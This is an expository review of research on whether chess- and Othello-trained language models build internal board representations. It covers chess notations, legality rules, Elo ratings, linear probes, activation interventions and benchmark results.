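# Board State, Legality and Player Skill in Chess-Trained Language Models

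## Chess notation, board states, ratings and probes

A chess-trained language model is a neural network that learns chess from written records of games. Its training text contains no picture of the board, no list of rules and, in most studies, no player ratings. The network learns only to predict the next symbol in the record, yet it ends up playing mostly legal and fairly competent chess. Since 2021, researchers have used such networks as a small test case for whether language models in general build an internal record of the situation behind a text or rely only on regularities in the text itself. This is hard to check with everyday language, but in chess the moves determine the true position exactly. For that reason, *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, treats chess as a test of state tracking.

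The board state is which piece, if any, stands on each of the 64 squares. A move-text model receives only the moves played so far and may or may not infer the board state from them. A board-input model receives the current position directly.

### Three ways to write chess down

Chess players name a square by a letter for its column, a to h from White's left, and a number for its row. The table shows the start of the Ruy Lopez opening in the three notations relevant to these studies.

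| Notation | The Ruy Lopez after five single moves |
|---|---|
| PGN | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 |
| UCI | e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 |
| FEN | r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3 |

A move in PGN (Portable Game Notation) consists of a letter for the piece, such as N for knight, followed by the target square. Pawn moves have no piece letter. "Nf3" leaves out where the knight came from, so a reader has to find the white knight that can reach f3. When two knights are each a jump away from the target square, PGN adds a letter to tell them apart only if both can legally move there, so finding the right knight can take some knowledge of the rules.

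UCI (Universal Chess Interface) notation gives a move's start and target squares, plus a letter for the new piece when a pawn promotes, as in e7e8q. It doesn't name the piece that moves, so g1f3 is a knight move only if a knight is on g1. It doesn't mark captures either. The moves a7a6 b5c6 d7c6 can remove a knight and a bishop from the board, but the text doesn't show this. When White castles with e1g1, the rook also moves from h1 to f1, and neither of those squares appears in the notation.

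FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) describes a position rather than a game. It lists the rows from the eighth down to the first, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. "1B2p3" is the fifth row: one empty square, a white bishop on b5, two empty squares, a black pawn on e5 and three empty squares. The fields after the board give the side to move (b), the remaining castling rights (KQkq, meaning all of them), the square open to an en passant capture (none), the number of single moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number. The board and these fields make up the full state. A board-input model can take a FEN string directly. The system in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), for example, passes one to a chess network, which feeds its output to a language model.

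PGN and UCI record moves but not where the pieces are, so a reader has to replay every move from the starting position. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that any valid sequence of moves from the start of a game determines one board state. Different move orders often reach the same position. The paper's own notation gives more detail than either standard, recording the piece, its starting and ending squares, and a flag for special cases such as castling or check, but a reader still has to replay the game to locate the pieces that did not move.

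Language models read and predict text in units called tokens, and studies differ in how they divide chess games into tokens. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used UCI text with each square as one token, for a vocabulary of 77. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) used PGN text with each character as one token, for a vocabulary of 32.

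### What makes a move legal

Toshniwal and colleagues point out that to produce a legal move, a model has to infer whose turn it is, represent where all the pieces stand, pick a piece that can move and choose a square it can legally move to. The last two steps involve several separate rules, and a model could learn some of them without the others.

If the Ruy Lopez continues with 3...d6 4.O-O, White has castled and only Black's pieces may move next. Bishops move along diagonals, knights jump in an L, and pawns advance straight but capture diagonally. Other pieces block most of these paths. The black rook on a8 can slide to b8, which the knight has left, but no further, because a black bishop is on c8.

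A move also may not leave the player's own king under attack. If the king is already attacked (in check), the player has to move it, capture the attacker or block the line. This rule is harder to see when a piece is pinned. The white bishop on b5, the black knight on c6 and the black king on e8 stand on one diagonal, and 3...d6 emptied d7, the square between knight and king. The knight can no longer move at all, because any move would expose the king to the bishop. On Black's third move, c6d4 was legal, and strong players have chosen it. One move later, the same four characters are illegal, although the move fits the knight's pattern and d4 is still empty.

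The full state determines which moves are legal, but the board state alone does not, because castling and en passant depend on earlier moves. White could castle because neither the king nor the h1 rook had moved, the squares between them were empty, and the king was not in check and neither crossed nor reached an attacked square. If the rook had moved to g1 and back earlier, the pieces would be on the same squares, but castling on that side would be illegal. An en passant capture is available for only one turn. With a white pawn on e5, if Black plays d7d5, White may reply e5d6 and remove the pawn on d5 as though it had advanced only one square. If the black pawn reached d5 in two separate moves, White cannot capture it this way.

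The usual measure of legality is the legal-move rate, the share of a model's predicted moves that the rules allow in the true position. Many positions contain no check, relevant pin or en passant capture, so a model can have a high overall rate and still have a poor grasp of those rules.

### Elo ratings

An Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength whose differences predict results. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player with rating Ra should then score, on average, against a player with rating Rb:

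E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

When a player rated 1700 faces one rated 1500, the stronger player's expected score is E = 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76, or about 76 points in 100 games. A 2700 player has the same expected score against a 2500 player because the formula uses only the rating difference. After each game, a player's rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less.

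Researchers also use the formula to estimate a chess model's rating from its results against a rated opponent. A program that scores 64 points in 100 games is about 100 rating points stronger than its opponent. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the opponent's rating, and ratings from different pools of players are not directly comparable. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, cautions that ratings on Lichess, the free site whose games many of these studies use, are commonly believed to be a few hundred points higher than those on other sites.

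### Training, activations, probes and interventions

In next-token training, a model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this over millions of games. It has no specific penalty for illegal moves, which simply never appear in the data. For games of random legal moves, the best possible prediction spreads its probability over the legal moves without favouring good ones, while for human games it favours the moves that people choose.

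Nearly all these models are transformers, a network design built from a stack of layers. For each token, the transformer carries a vector, 512 numbers long in several of the models studied, from the bottom of the stack to the top. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes the information at the current token. Each adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final vector. Because the outputs are added, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) can split any weighted sum of the residual stream's entries into the contributions of single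 components.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activation vectors, usually while the model stays frozen. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a supervised way to find directions in activation space that represent classes of interest. For one chess square, the probe multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix W and converts the result into probabilities, p = softmax(Wx), over 13 classes, which are the six white pieces, the six black pieces and empty. A non-linear probe adds a hidden layer, so it can do more computation of its own. Neel Nanda describes the extreme case in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, where a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from scratch, so its success would reflect the probe's own computation.

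Even a linear probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned, since many squares are empty and a white pawn never stands on the first row. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights and compare the scores. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) generalises this comparison by placing each score between a floor, which simple inputs already reach, and a ceiling, which the full input allows. It reports (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor). With a floor of 0.75 and a ceiling of 1, for example, a score of 0.90 covers 60% of the available range.

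If a probe passes these checks and locates the knight on c6 almost every time, the activations contain the knight's position in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. But probing is "correlational, not causal", as Nanda and colleagues write, so this result doesn't show that any later layer uses the information. It could be a leftover, or a by-product of some other computation that happens to track the knight.

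An intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. The researcher changes the activations while the model runs, keeps the input text the same, and observes the output. With a linear probe, the change can be x′ = x + αd, where d is the probe's direction for some fact about the board and α sets the size of the push. For example, a researcher could erase the knight on c6 from the activations in the Ruy Lopez after 3.Bb5. Moves by that knight should lose their probability, and the pawn move c7c6, which the knight had blocked, should gain some. The move d7d6 should also lose its probability, because the bishop now pins the d7 pawn to the king. If the predictions shift this way, the model's moves depend on the edited information. A failed edit is harder to interpret, since the push may have been too strong, been applied at the wrong layer, or missed a second copy of the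 same information.

### The Othello precedent

Researchers first combined these methods on Othello, a game simpler than chess. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips the opposing discs it encloses in a straight line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) drew on the chess work of Toshniwal and colleagues, which had tested predicted moves but had not examined the form of any internal board. They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on move sequences alone. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games, a fifth of which they held back for validation.

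To rule out memorisation, they also trained a version on data that excluded every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error each kind of probe reached at any layer.

| Othello-GPT version | Illegal top predictions | Linear probe error | Non-linear probe error |
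|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Human championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Linear probes were barely more accurate on trained models than on an untrained network, while non-linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly from the model trained on random games. Li and colleagues then edited single squares by adjusting the activations until the probe's output matched the altered board. The model's predicted set of moves differed from the legal set for the altered board by an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce. They concluded that the model represents the board internally, uses that representation to predict moves, and encodes it in an essentially non-linear way.

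Nanda and colleagues overturned that last conclusion. They relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, from the viewpoint of the player to move, and a linear probe on the random-game model reached 99.6% accuracy, against 75% with the labels black, white and empty. If m is +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and b is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then a disc is black exactly when m × b = +1. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, so it can't form that product, but a probe with a hidden layer can. Adding the new directions to the residual stream changed the predicted moves about as well as the earlier, more elaborate edits had (0.10 errors). *MetaOthello* (2026) has since found the same linear code in models trained on variants of the rules.

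Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the Othello model often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, which suggests that it also uses shortcuts. Edits to the board representation still worked in those positions, so the shortcuts do not seem to replace it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned Othello models on small new tasks and found that their generalisation did not follow the board state. I think this result bears on whether a model uses its board representation for other tasks, which is a stricter test than whether it uses it to predict moves.

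Karvonen describes the results on the championship model, which was trained on human games, as poor, and Nanda's post judges its internal board to be much worse than the random-game model's. The figures in the table are a little better than those descriptions suggest. An error of 9.4% means about six wrong squares out of 64, compared with one for the random-game model and sixteen for the untrained network. Nanda and colleagues tested only the random-game model, so their linear result doesn't show whether the same holds for human games. The two training sets differed in size, by a factor of more than a hundred, and in the kind of play, and either difference could have caused the gap. If the kind of play caused it, the Othello findings would be weak evidence about models trained on text that people wrote, since nobody can generate such text by sampling evenly from everything the rules permit.

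Chess offered a way to separate the two explanations. Billions of human games are available online, and Karvonen downloaded 16 million of them from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello collection. The rules are also more complex than Othello's, with six types of piece, pins, castling and promotion. Nanda argues that the board may still be easier to track than in Othello, because chess pieces never change colour and a model can often locate a piece from that piece's last move, whereas one Othello move can flip discs far away.

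Human games also differ from random games in that the players vary in strength, and the Lichess records include their ratings. Karvonen left the ratings out of the training text and used them only to label games for a probe, so any information about a player's strength in the activations must come from the moves.

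## Testing board knowledge through predicted moves

A UCI move gives the start square first, so a tester can stop a game after that square and see which destination the model predicts for the piece. Toshniwal and colleagues built their tests on this property. The tests use only the model's next token, so they require no probe or access to activations.

### Prompting with a start square

"Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking" uses the design of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer that OpenAI built for English text, but trains it from scratch on chess games, without any English text. The games came from Millionbase, a free collection of close to 2.9 million games of good quality. The largest training set had 200,000 games, and two subsets had 50,000 and 15,000. The tests used 1,000 other games, cut off after 51 to 100 moves (counting each player's moves separately), when memorised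 openings are of little use. None of these beginnings appeared in the training data.

Their example starts with the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, followed by the single token f1. White's bishop is on f1, and the e-pawn's advance has opened its diagonal, so the legal end squares are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If the model predicts g1, it has probably lost track of which piece is on f1, since a rook, queen or king could move sideways to g1 but a bishop cannot. If it predicts g2, the direction is right for a bishop, but White's own pawn is on that square, so the mistake is about a piece other than the one moving.

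The test has two versions. One prompts the model with the piece the player actually moved next, and the other with a different piece that had at least one legal move, such as the knight on f3. Both leave out pawns, whose moves are too limited to be informative. Toshniwal and colleagues counted how often the model's top prediction was legal. They also computed R-precision, the share of the model's R most probable squares that are legal, where R is the piece's number of legal end squares. For the bishop on f1, R is 5.

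| Training games | Legal, piece actually moved | Legal, another piece | R-precision, piece actually moved | Same square as the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 26.7% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 80.6% | 42.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 85.6% | 52.0% |

A random choice among the legal squares would match the player's move 19.6% of the time, so a piece had about five legal squares on average. The model trained on the most games matched the player's move on more than half of the prompts, so it had learned something about good moves as well as legal ones.

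### Prompting with a piece letter

The end square a model predicts depends on both where the pieces are and where a player would want to move them. To test only whether the model knows where the pieces are, Toshniwal and colleagues needed a prompt that indicates a knight moves next and leaves the model to predict its start square. Neither UCI nor PGN provides such a prompt, because UCI has no piece letters and PGN puts the target square after the letter.

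They solved this by adding piece letters to a random share of the moves in the training games, a method they call randomly annotated piece types (RAP). With RAP, the opening e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 might appear in training as e2 e4 P e7 e5 g1 f3, with a letter on the second move only. At test time, the game has no letters except one that the tester adds at the end. After the six-move example, the model should follow the letter N with f3 or b1, where White's knights are. A share of 15% worked best for the largest training set and 25% for the two smaller ones.

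After training on 200,000 games with RAP, the model's top prediction was the square of a movable piece of the right type in 100% of cases when the letter matched the piece that the player moved, and in 99.6% when the letter stood for another type. R-precision was almost the same (100% and 99.5%), so when two knights could move, the model nearly always ranked both of their squares above all others. When the model was trained on 15,000 games, its top prediction was correct in 91.3% of cases where the letter matched the player's piece.

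These are the best scores in the paper, but they don't cover the whole board state. The prompts test only pieces that the side to move can move, and they exclude pawns, enemy pieces and empty squares. Some of them also depend on the rules. In the example, h1 is the only correct answer for R because the rook on a1 cannot move. RAP is also a form of supervision, since the letters identify the piece on the start square in roughly one move in seven. The 100% score therefore comes from a model trained with some piece labels, and evidence about models trained on plain moves has to come from their mistakes.

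### Which illegal moves the models predict

Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the illegal end squares into four classes. Squares that no piece could reach from the start square occurred fewer than five times per 1,000 prompts. The table shows the other three classes, also per 1,000 prompts. In each cell, the first number is for the piece that the player moved and the second is for another piece.

| Training set | Wrong type of piece | Path or square blocked | Own king left in check |
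|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 games | 168 / 173 | 48 / 90 | 40 / 80 |
| 15,000 games with RAP | 20 / 17 | 58 / 96 | 38 / 81 |
| 50,000 games | 16 / 15 | 30 / 54 | 25 / 72 |
| 200,000 games | 1 / 4 | 10 / 26 | 12 / 49 |

The model trained on 200,000 plain games almost never moved a piece in a way its type doesn't allow. Its input never included piece letters, so it must have inferred from the moves which piece stood on the start square. I think this is better evidence of piece tracking in a move-text model than the perfect score with RAP.

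The other two classes of error, blocked paths and exposed kings, fell more slowly. To avoid them, a model has to combine the locations of several pieces, each of which depends on the earlier moves. RAP barely affected them, even on the smallest training set, where it removed most errors about the type of piece. When the prompt named a piece that the player had not moved, rooks accounted for the most blocked moves (17 errors in 267 prompts, against 3 in 355 when the player had moved the rook). Blocked moves also covered longer distances than legal ones.

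The errors that left the king in check were concentrated in a small group of positions. When the king was already in check and the prompt named a different piece, the model made this error in 7 of 26 cases if the player had moved that piece and in 16 of 33 if not. When the king was not in check and the prompt named another piece, the model never made this error in more than 1,400 cases. These easy cases make up most of the test, so the model can have a legal-move rate of 92% overall and still fail on about half of the hardest prompts.

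The test also provides little evidence about pins. It only uses pieces that have a legal move, so a knight pinned to its king, like the one on c6 in the Ruy Lopez after 3...d6 4.O-O, can never be the prompt. A pinned bishop or rook can be the prompt if it can move along the line of the pin, but the paper doesn't report these cases separately.

### How much of the game a model needs

A player who remembers the full state doesn't need the moves that led to it. Toshniwal and colleagues tested whether their models could predict moves from less of the game record. In one version, they limited attention to the last 50 tokens, or about 25 single moves, while the test games were at least twice as long. For the piece that the player moved, the share of predicted end squares that were legal dropped from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000 training games and from 74.0% to 69.5% with 15,000.

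The effect with 200,000 games is less certain. The paper lists the same five scores for the 50-token model as for the Performer, a transformer that approximates full attention to save computation. The Performer's separate error counts match these scores, so the row for the 50-token model may be a copying mistake.

They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps only a fixed-size summary of what came before. It reached 73.8% with 50,000 games and 93.4% with 200,000, which narrowed its gap with the full transformer from 19 points to about 4. They conclude that high performance requires access to the whole game, but the shrinking gap suggests only that a network without this access needs more games to learn the same thing. The LSTM was also smaller, with 32 million parameters against 85 million, which could explain some of the difference. *Chess-World-Model*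 has since tested the question directly by requiring networks to output the exact board that a sequence of moves produces.

### Ignorance of the rules or a preference for sensible moves

The transformer's R-precision of about 85% may understate its knowledge of the rules, because the model learned from people who were trying to win, and they avoid many legal moves. In the example, the bishop can legally move from f1 to a6, but the pawn on b7 would capture it there. A model that imitates strong players well gives a6 almost no probability. If an illegal square gets slightly more, R-precision for this prompt drops to 80%, even if the model represents the board accurately.

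Prompts that name another piece have the same problem. In one position from the paper, Black is in check and the prompt names the queen on c8. The queen's only legal move is to c7, where it blocks the check, but the model predicted c6. The model may have been unable to work out which square blocks the check. Or it may have had that information but never needed it for a move like this, because strong players would move a different piece in that position. A perfect predictor would still predict c7, since anyone who moves the queen has to put it there. But such cases are so rare in training that getting them wrong adds almost nothing to the model's training loss.

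Toshniwal and colleagues mention both possibilities and a third, which is that the two versions of the test use different mixes of pieces. The king was the prompt in 130 of 1,000 cases when they followed the player's choice and in 318 when they picked another piece, and king moves can easily be illegal because they land on an attacked square. This accounts for only part of the gap, because the king's own error rate with no check on the board was also higher in the second version, at 31 in 296 against 4 in 101.

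Other results in the paper show that preference can't be the whole explanation either. With the same 200,000 training games, the legal rate for the other piece rose from 91.9% to 94.6% in a 24-layer model, and to 95.2% in a model that received a piece letter with every move, in training and in testing. The players' preferences were the same in these games, so some of the original errors must have come from a weaker grasp of the position or the rules. Each change removed at least a third of the illegal top predictions for these prompts, but raised R-precision only from 83.8% to about 86%, less than a sixth of the way to 100%. That is what one would expect if most of the shortfall in R-precision comes from preference.

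The prompts can't show how much each cause contributes to a particular error. Training on random legal games, as in the Othello work, would remove the preference, but this study didn't do that. It also didn't use adversarial tests, which can search for legal games that lead a model into illegal moves.

### Asking general language models for the position

Unlike move-text models, general language models such as GPT-4o are trained on text that includes rulebooks, chess commentary and FEN strings, and a tester can ask them in English where the pieces are. Testers usually ask the model to convert a game from PGN to FEN. The 2023 work on ChessGPT, an early language model for chess, used two scores for such answers. Board accuracy is the share of squares the model gets right, and edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the predicted string into the true one.

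Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) object in *Tracking World States with Language Models* that both scores can be high even when the predicted board is useless. A board that lacks only a king still has more than 98% of its squares right, but no normal game can continue from it. They instead compare the moves that the predicted and true boards allow. A program plays m random legal moves from the predicted board and checks whether the same sequence is legal from the true board. Precision, p_m, is the share of sequences that pass. Recall, r_m, is the share of sequences generated from the true board that are legal from the predicted one.

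Suppose a model reproduces the Ruy Lopez position after 3.Bb5 correctly except for a missing black pawn on d7. On the predicted board, Black's queen and light-squared bishop can move through d7, which lowers precision. The knight on c6 is pinned to the king, so several moves that are legal on the true board are missing, which lowers recall.

Precision falls quickly with the length of the sequence. If each move has the same chance p of being legal on the true board, then:

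p_m = p^m

Long sequences therefore almost never pass, so estimating their pass rate by counting successes takes an enormous sample. Harang and colleagues instead estimate the chance of passing each step, given that the earlier steps passed, and multiply these estimates. If p is again constant, the sample they need grows with the square of m rather than exponentially.

They then took 10,000 Lichess games, cut them at lengths between 5 and 50 moves, and asked GPT-4o for the FEN. With m = 4, average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. By the formula above, these correspond to per-move chances of roughly 88% and 35%. After five moves, GPT-4o did far better than random boards, which scored about 0.0008, but by 50 moves its boards allowed very different play from the real ones.

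The new score and edit distance mostly ranked the answers in a similar order (Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.69 overall). The agreement weakened as games got longer and almost vanished for the longest games, where the model does worst, so the choice of score matters most there.

A bad FEN doesn't prove that a model has lost track of the position. Harang and colleagues say that formatting errors can spoil an answer, and that rewording the request or letting the model reason step by step can change the result substantially. They also write that the probability of a legal next move stayed near one. If that probability refers to moves GPT-4o chose, the model could continue a game legally without being able to write down the board. If it refers to moves from the predicted boards, it is hard to reconcile with a precision of 0.015 only four moves deep.

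Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (May 2025, cited in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, 2026) also tests conversion to FEN. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a related task. It counts false statements about worlds whose true state a program can check, including chess. In the memory test, the model gets a long sequence of moves without a board and must answer a question about captures. In the perceptual test, it sees the board as a grid of characters and must say, for example, whether one piece can capture another or whether a piece is defended. The table gives the error rates of four models with and without "thinking", the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers.

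| Model | Memory, thinking | Memory, no thinking | Board in view, thinking | Board in view, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 85.4% | 0.0% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1% | 29.2% | 22.7% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 31.3% | 10.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 83.3% | 7.3% | 49.3% |

GPT-4o, which never writes such reasoning, erred on 91.7% of the memory questions. Its low scores in the earlier study are therefore a poor guide to what a 2026 model can do when it can write out its reasoning. But the memory test had only about 50 questions, and answering a question about captures doesn't require knowing the full board position. The benchmark records move histories in PGN, which marks each capture with an x, so a model might find part of the answer in the text alone.

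With the board in view, GPT-5.5 without thinking still got nearly half of the questions wrong, so some of its failures on the memory test may come from weak chess reasoning rather than from losing track of the pieces. The token budgets were also very unequal, with up to 16,000 for thinking and 256 for an answer. Liu and colleagues warn, about another part of the benchmark, that a score gap under such unequal budgets is an upper limit on the difference in ability, not a controlled comparison. Even with the larger budget, GPT-5.4-mini failed three out of four memory questions.

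With thousands of tokens available, a model can replay the game one move at a time and write down the position as it goes, so that later steps can read part of the board state from the text. The transformer that Toshniwal and colleagues trained had to predict the end square directly from the list of moves, without writing out the position, so whatever it knew about the position at that moment had to be in its activations.

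## Reading piece positions from a model's activations

Karvonen used linear probes to look for the board inside two transformers trained only on PGN text.

### Two models trained on Lichess games

The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. Both have a residual stream 512 numbers wide. They learned from the same 16 million Lichess games by predicting one character at a time, so a move like Nf3 takes three predictions. Their input can be up to 1,023 characters long, or about 92 turns.

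The 8-layer model makes legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer model 99.8%. To measure their strength, Karvonen had them play Stockfish 16 at level 0, its weakest setting, with a tenth of a second per move. Karvonen puts this opponent at about 1300 Elo. The 8-layer model scored 46% and the 16-layer model 64%, which correspond to ratings of about 1270 and 1400 under the Elo formula. If a game was still going after 90 turns, Stockfish evaluated the position, and a side ahead by more than a pawn got the win.

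The models did not simply replay training games. Karvonen sampled 100 of their games at random and found that by the tenth turn, none matched any training game. A model could still play legal moves by reusing fragments of training games, such as a common manoeuvre in a familiar type of position, so the legal-move rate alone doesn't show that it keeps track of the pieces.

### From 512 numbers to a piece

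Suppose a language model reads the start of a game, "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.", which stops just before White's third move. The researcher saves the 512 numbers in the residual stream at the last character, for example after layer 6. The probe for the square f3 is a 512-by-13 matrix of weights that converts these numbers into a probability for each of the 13 classes. For f3, "white knight" should have the highest probability. The square g1 has its own matrix, which should give "empty" the highest probability.

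One matrix has 6,656 weights, so a group of 64 matrices, one for each square, has about 426,000. Karvonen trained two groups per layer, one for White's moves and one for Black's. White's group uses the activations at each full stop, and Black's uses those at the space before each Black move, according to Karvonen's blog post on the work.

With a separate group of classifiers for each player's moves, Karvonen could use the mine-or-yours labels that had worked for Othello. At a full stop in the game notation it is always White's turn, so "white knight" and "my knight" mean the same thing there. A single group trained on both players' moves with white and black labels classified only 86% of squares correctly.

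These reading points also avoid the middle of a move. After the f in Nf3, the move is only partly written, so there is no clear board to compare with. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) also reports that linear probes find little board information at some characters of a PGN text. The probe results therefore apply to the points between moves, and the board may not be readable at every character.

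Karvonen trained the probes on five passes through 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. The language models had seen none of these games. At the best layer, the probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the 16-layer model and 99.1% for the 8-layer model. On untrained networks of the same sizes, the best probes reached 74.7% and 75.0%.

The blog post, published about two months before the paper, gives lower figures of 98.6% and 98.0% for the trained models and about 71% for the untrained ones. Karvonen reran some of the experiments with larger samples for the paper. The untrained models' scores rose too, so the improvement probably comes from the probes or the test positions rather than from better language models. The post also reports 99.2% for a 16-layer model trained on games that Stockfish played, so the method isn't limited to human games.

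### Why an untrained network gets three squares in four right

Most squares are empty most of the time. Half of the board is empty at the start, and each capture empties more of it.

In Lichess games, a probe that always predicted "empty" would be right a little over 60% of the time, as roughly estimated from figures in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026). Li and colleagues found that the same guess was right 53% of the time in Othello. Balogh and Jelasity measured a probe's accuracy on all squares, and then only on squares that have a piece or where the probe predicts one. All of the probe's errors fall in this smaller group, so dividing the error rate on all squares by the error rate in the group gives the group's share of the board, which is about 37%, or 24 squares.

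An untrained network gets from 60% to 75% largely because its activations indicate how far the game has gone. Even with random weights, the residual stream carries each character's position in the text. A probe can therefore learn that a1 has a rook and e1 a king near the beginning, and that these squares are more often empty later.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues measured how much this can contribute. They reconstructed boards from the first layer of a trained chess model, which contains very little board information, with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features). They scored the result by F1, which combines precision, the share of predicted pieces that are really there, with recall, the share of real pieces that the method finds:

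F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With pieces on their starting squares left out, the F1 score was 0.01. With those pieces included, it rose to 0.52.

F1 is also more informative than accuracy for individual types of piece, since a probe that never predicts a knight can still be right about knights on 97% of squares. The table gives Karvonen's scores for the 16-layer model and its untrained copy, both read after layer 12. "Own" means pieces of the side to move.

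| Piece | Trained, own | Trained, opponent's | Untrained, own | Untrained, opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.644 | 0.667 |
| Queen | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| Rook | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.646 | 0.647 |
| Bishop | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| Knight | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.499 | 0.473 |
| Pawn | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.631 | 0.602 |

For empty squares, the scores were 0.997 for the trained model and 0.818 for the untrained one. The untrained model's scores are consistent with a probe that mostly detects the stage of the game. They are highest for kings and rooks, which tend to stay on their starting squares for a long time or castle to predictable ones, and lowest for bishops and knights, which move early and can go to many squares. In the trained model, bishops and knights are as easy to locate as anything else.

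The trained model's lowest scores are for the opponent's king, queen and rooks. Every board has one enemy king, so its F1 score of 0.983 means the probe misplaces or misses it in roughly one position in 60. In the 8-layer model, the opponent's pieces of every type score lower than the player's own. One possible reason is that the player must move one of their own pieces next, so errors about those pieces increase the training loss more. Another is that the opponent has just moved, and the network has had only a few characters to update that piece's position. Karvonen didn't test either explanation.

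The most convincing comparison comes from later work by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, which left out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares. The linear probe's F1 score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 on the 8-layer model, but was 0.26 on an untrained network of the same design. Most of what the probe gets right on the untrained network can therefore be guessed without following the game, while the trained model's activations also show where the moved pieces are.

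One of Karvonen's heat maps is less informative. It shows that the probe is very confident that the black king is not on White's side of the board. Black kings rarely go there in human games, so a probe could learn this without any information about the game in question, though the paper presents it as a sign of a reasonable internal board.

### Layers and directions

In the 8-layer model, the probes are most accurate after layer 6. In the 16-layer model, they don't reach similar accuracy until layer 12, though they eventually become more accurate than in the smaller model. Karvonen points out that it would seem more efficient to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. Karvonen's blog post suggests that the network computes many things in parallel.

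Next-token training doesn't reward a network for working out the whole board in an early layer, as long as each piece's location is available to the layers that need it. Earlier layers may also contain locations in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probe accuracy therefore peaks where the whole board is easiest to read, which may be later than the layer where the model first has the information it needs for a particular move. In a model trained on Othello, Nanda and colleagues could already read the board with high accuracy after layer 4 of 8.

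*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), a preprint without peer review, also finds that probes are most accurate in the later layers, in this case of a 12-layer model trained on UCI text from 94 million Lichess games. The probe weights for a black knight on c6, for example, are approximately the sum of those for any knight on c6 and those for any black piece on c6. The activations thus appear to encode type and colour separately, so the 12 kinds of piece don't each require an unrelated direction.

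The preprint also reports that the residual stream is path-independent, meaning that the same position produces the same internal state whichever order of moves led to it. This would be strong evidence that the model represents the board rather than summarizing recent moves. But path independence can hold only approximately, because castling rights depend on earlier moves and because the activations in Karvonen's models also contain information about the players' strength, which has to come from the whole game.

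### How often the whole board is right

An accuracy of 99.6% sounds almost perfect, but it is an average over single squares. With 64 squares, it means about 0.26 wrong squares per board, or one error in every four positions. The 8-layer model's 99.1% means 0.58 wrong squares per board. If each square had the same chance p of being right and the errors were independent, the share of perfect boards would be:

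p^64, so 0.996^64 ≈ 0.77 and 0.991^64 ≈ 0.56

By this estimate, the probe gets at least one square wrong in 23% of positions for the larger model and 44% for the smaller one.

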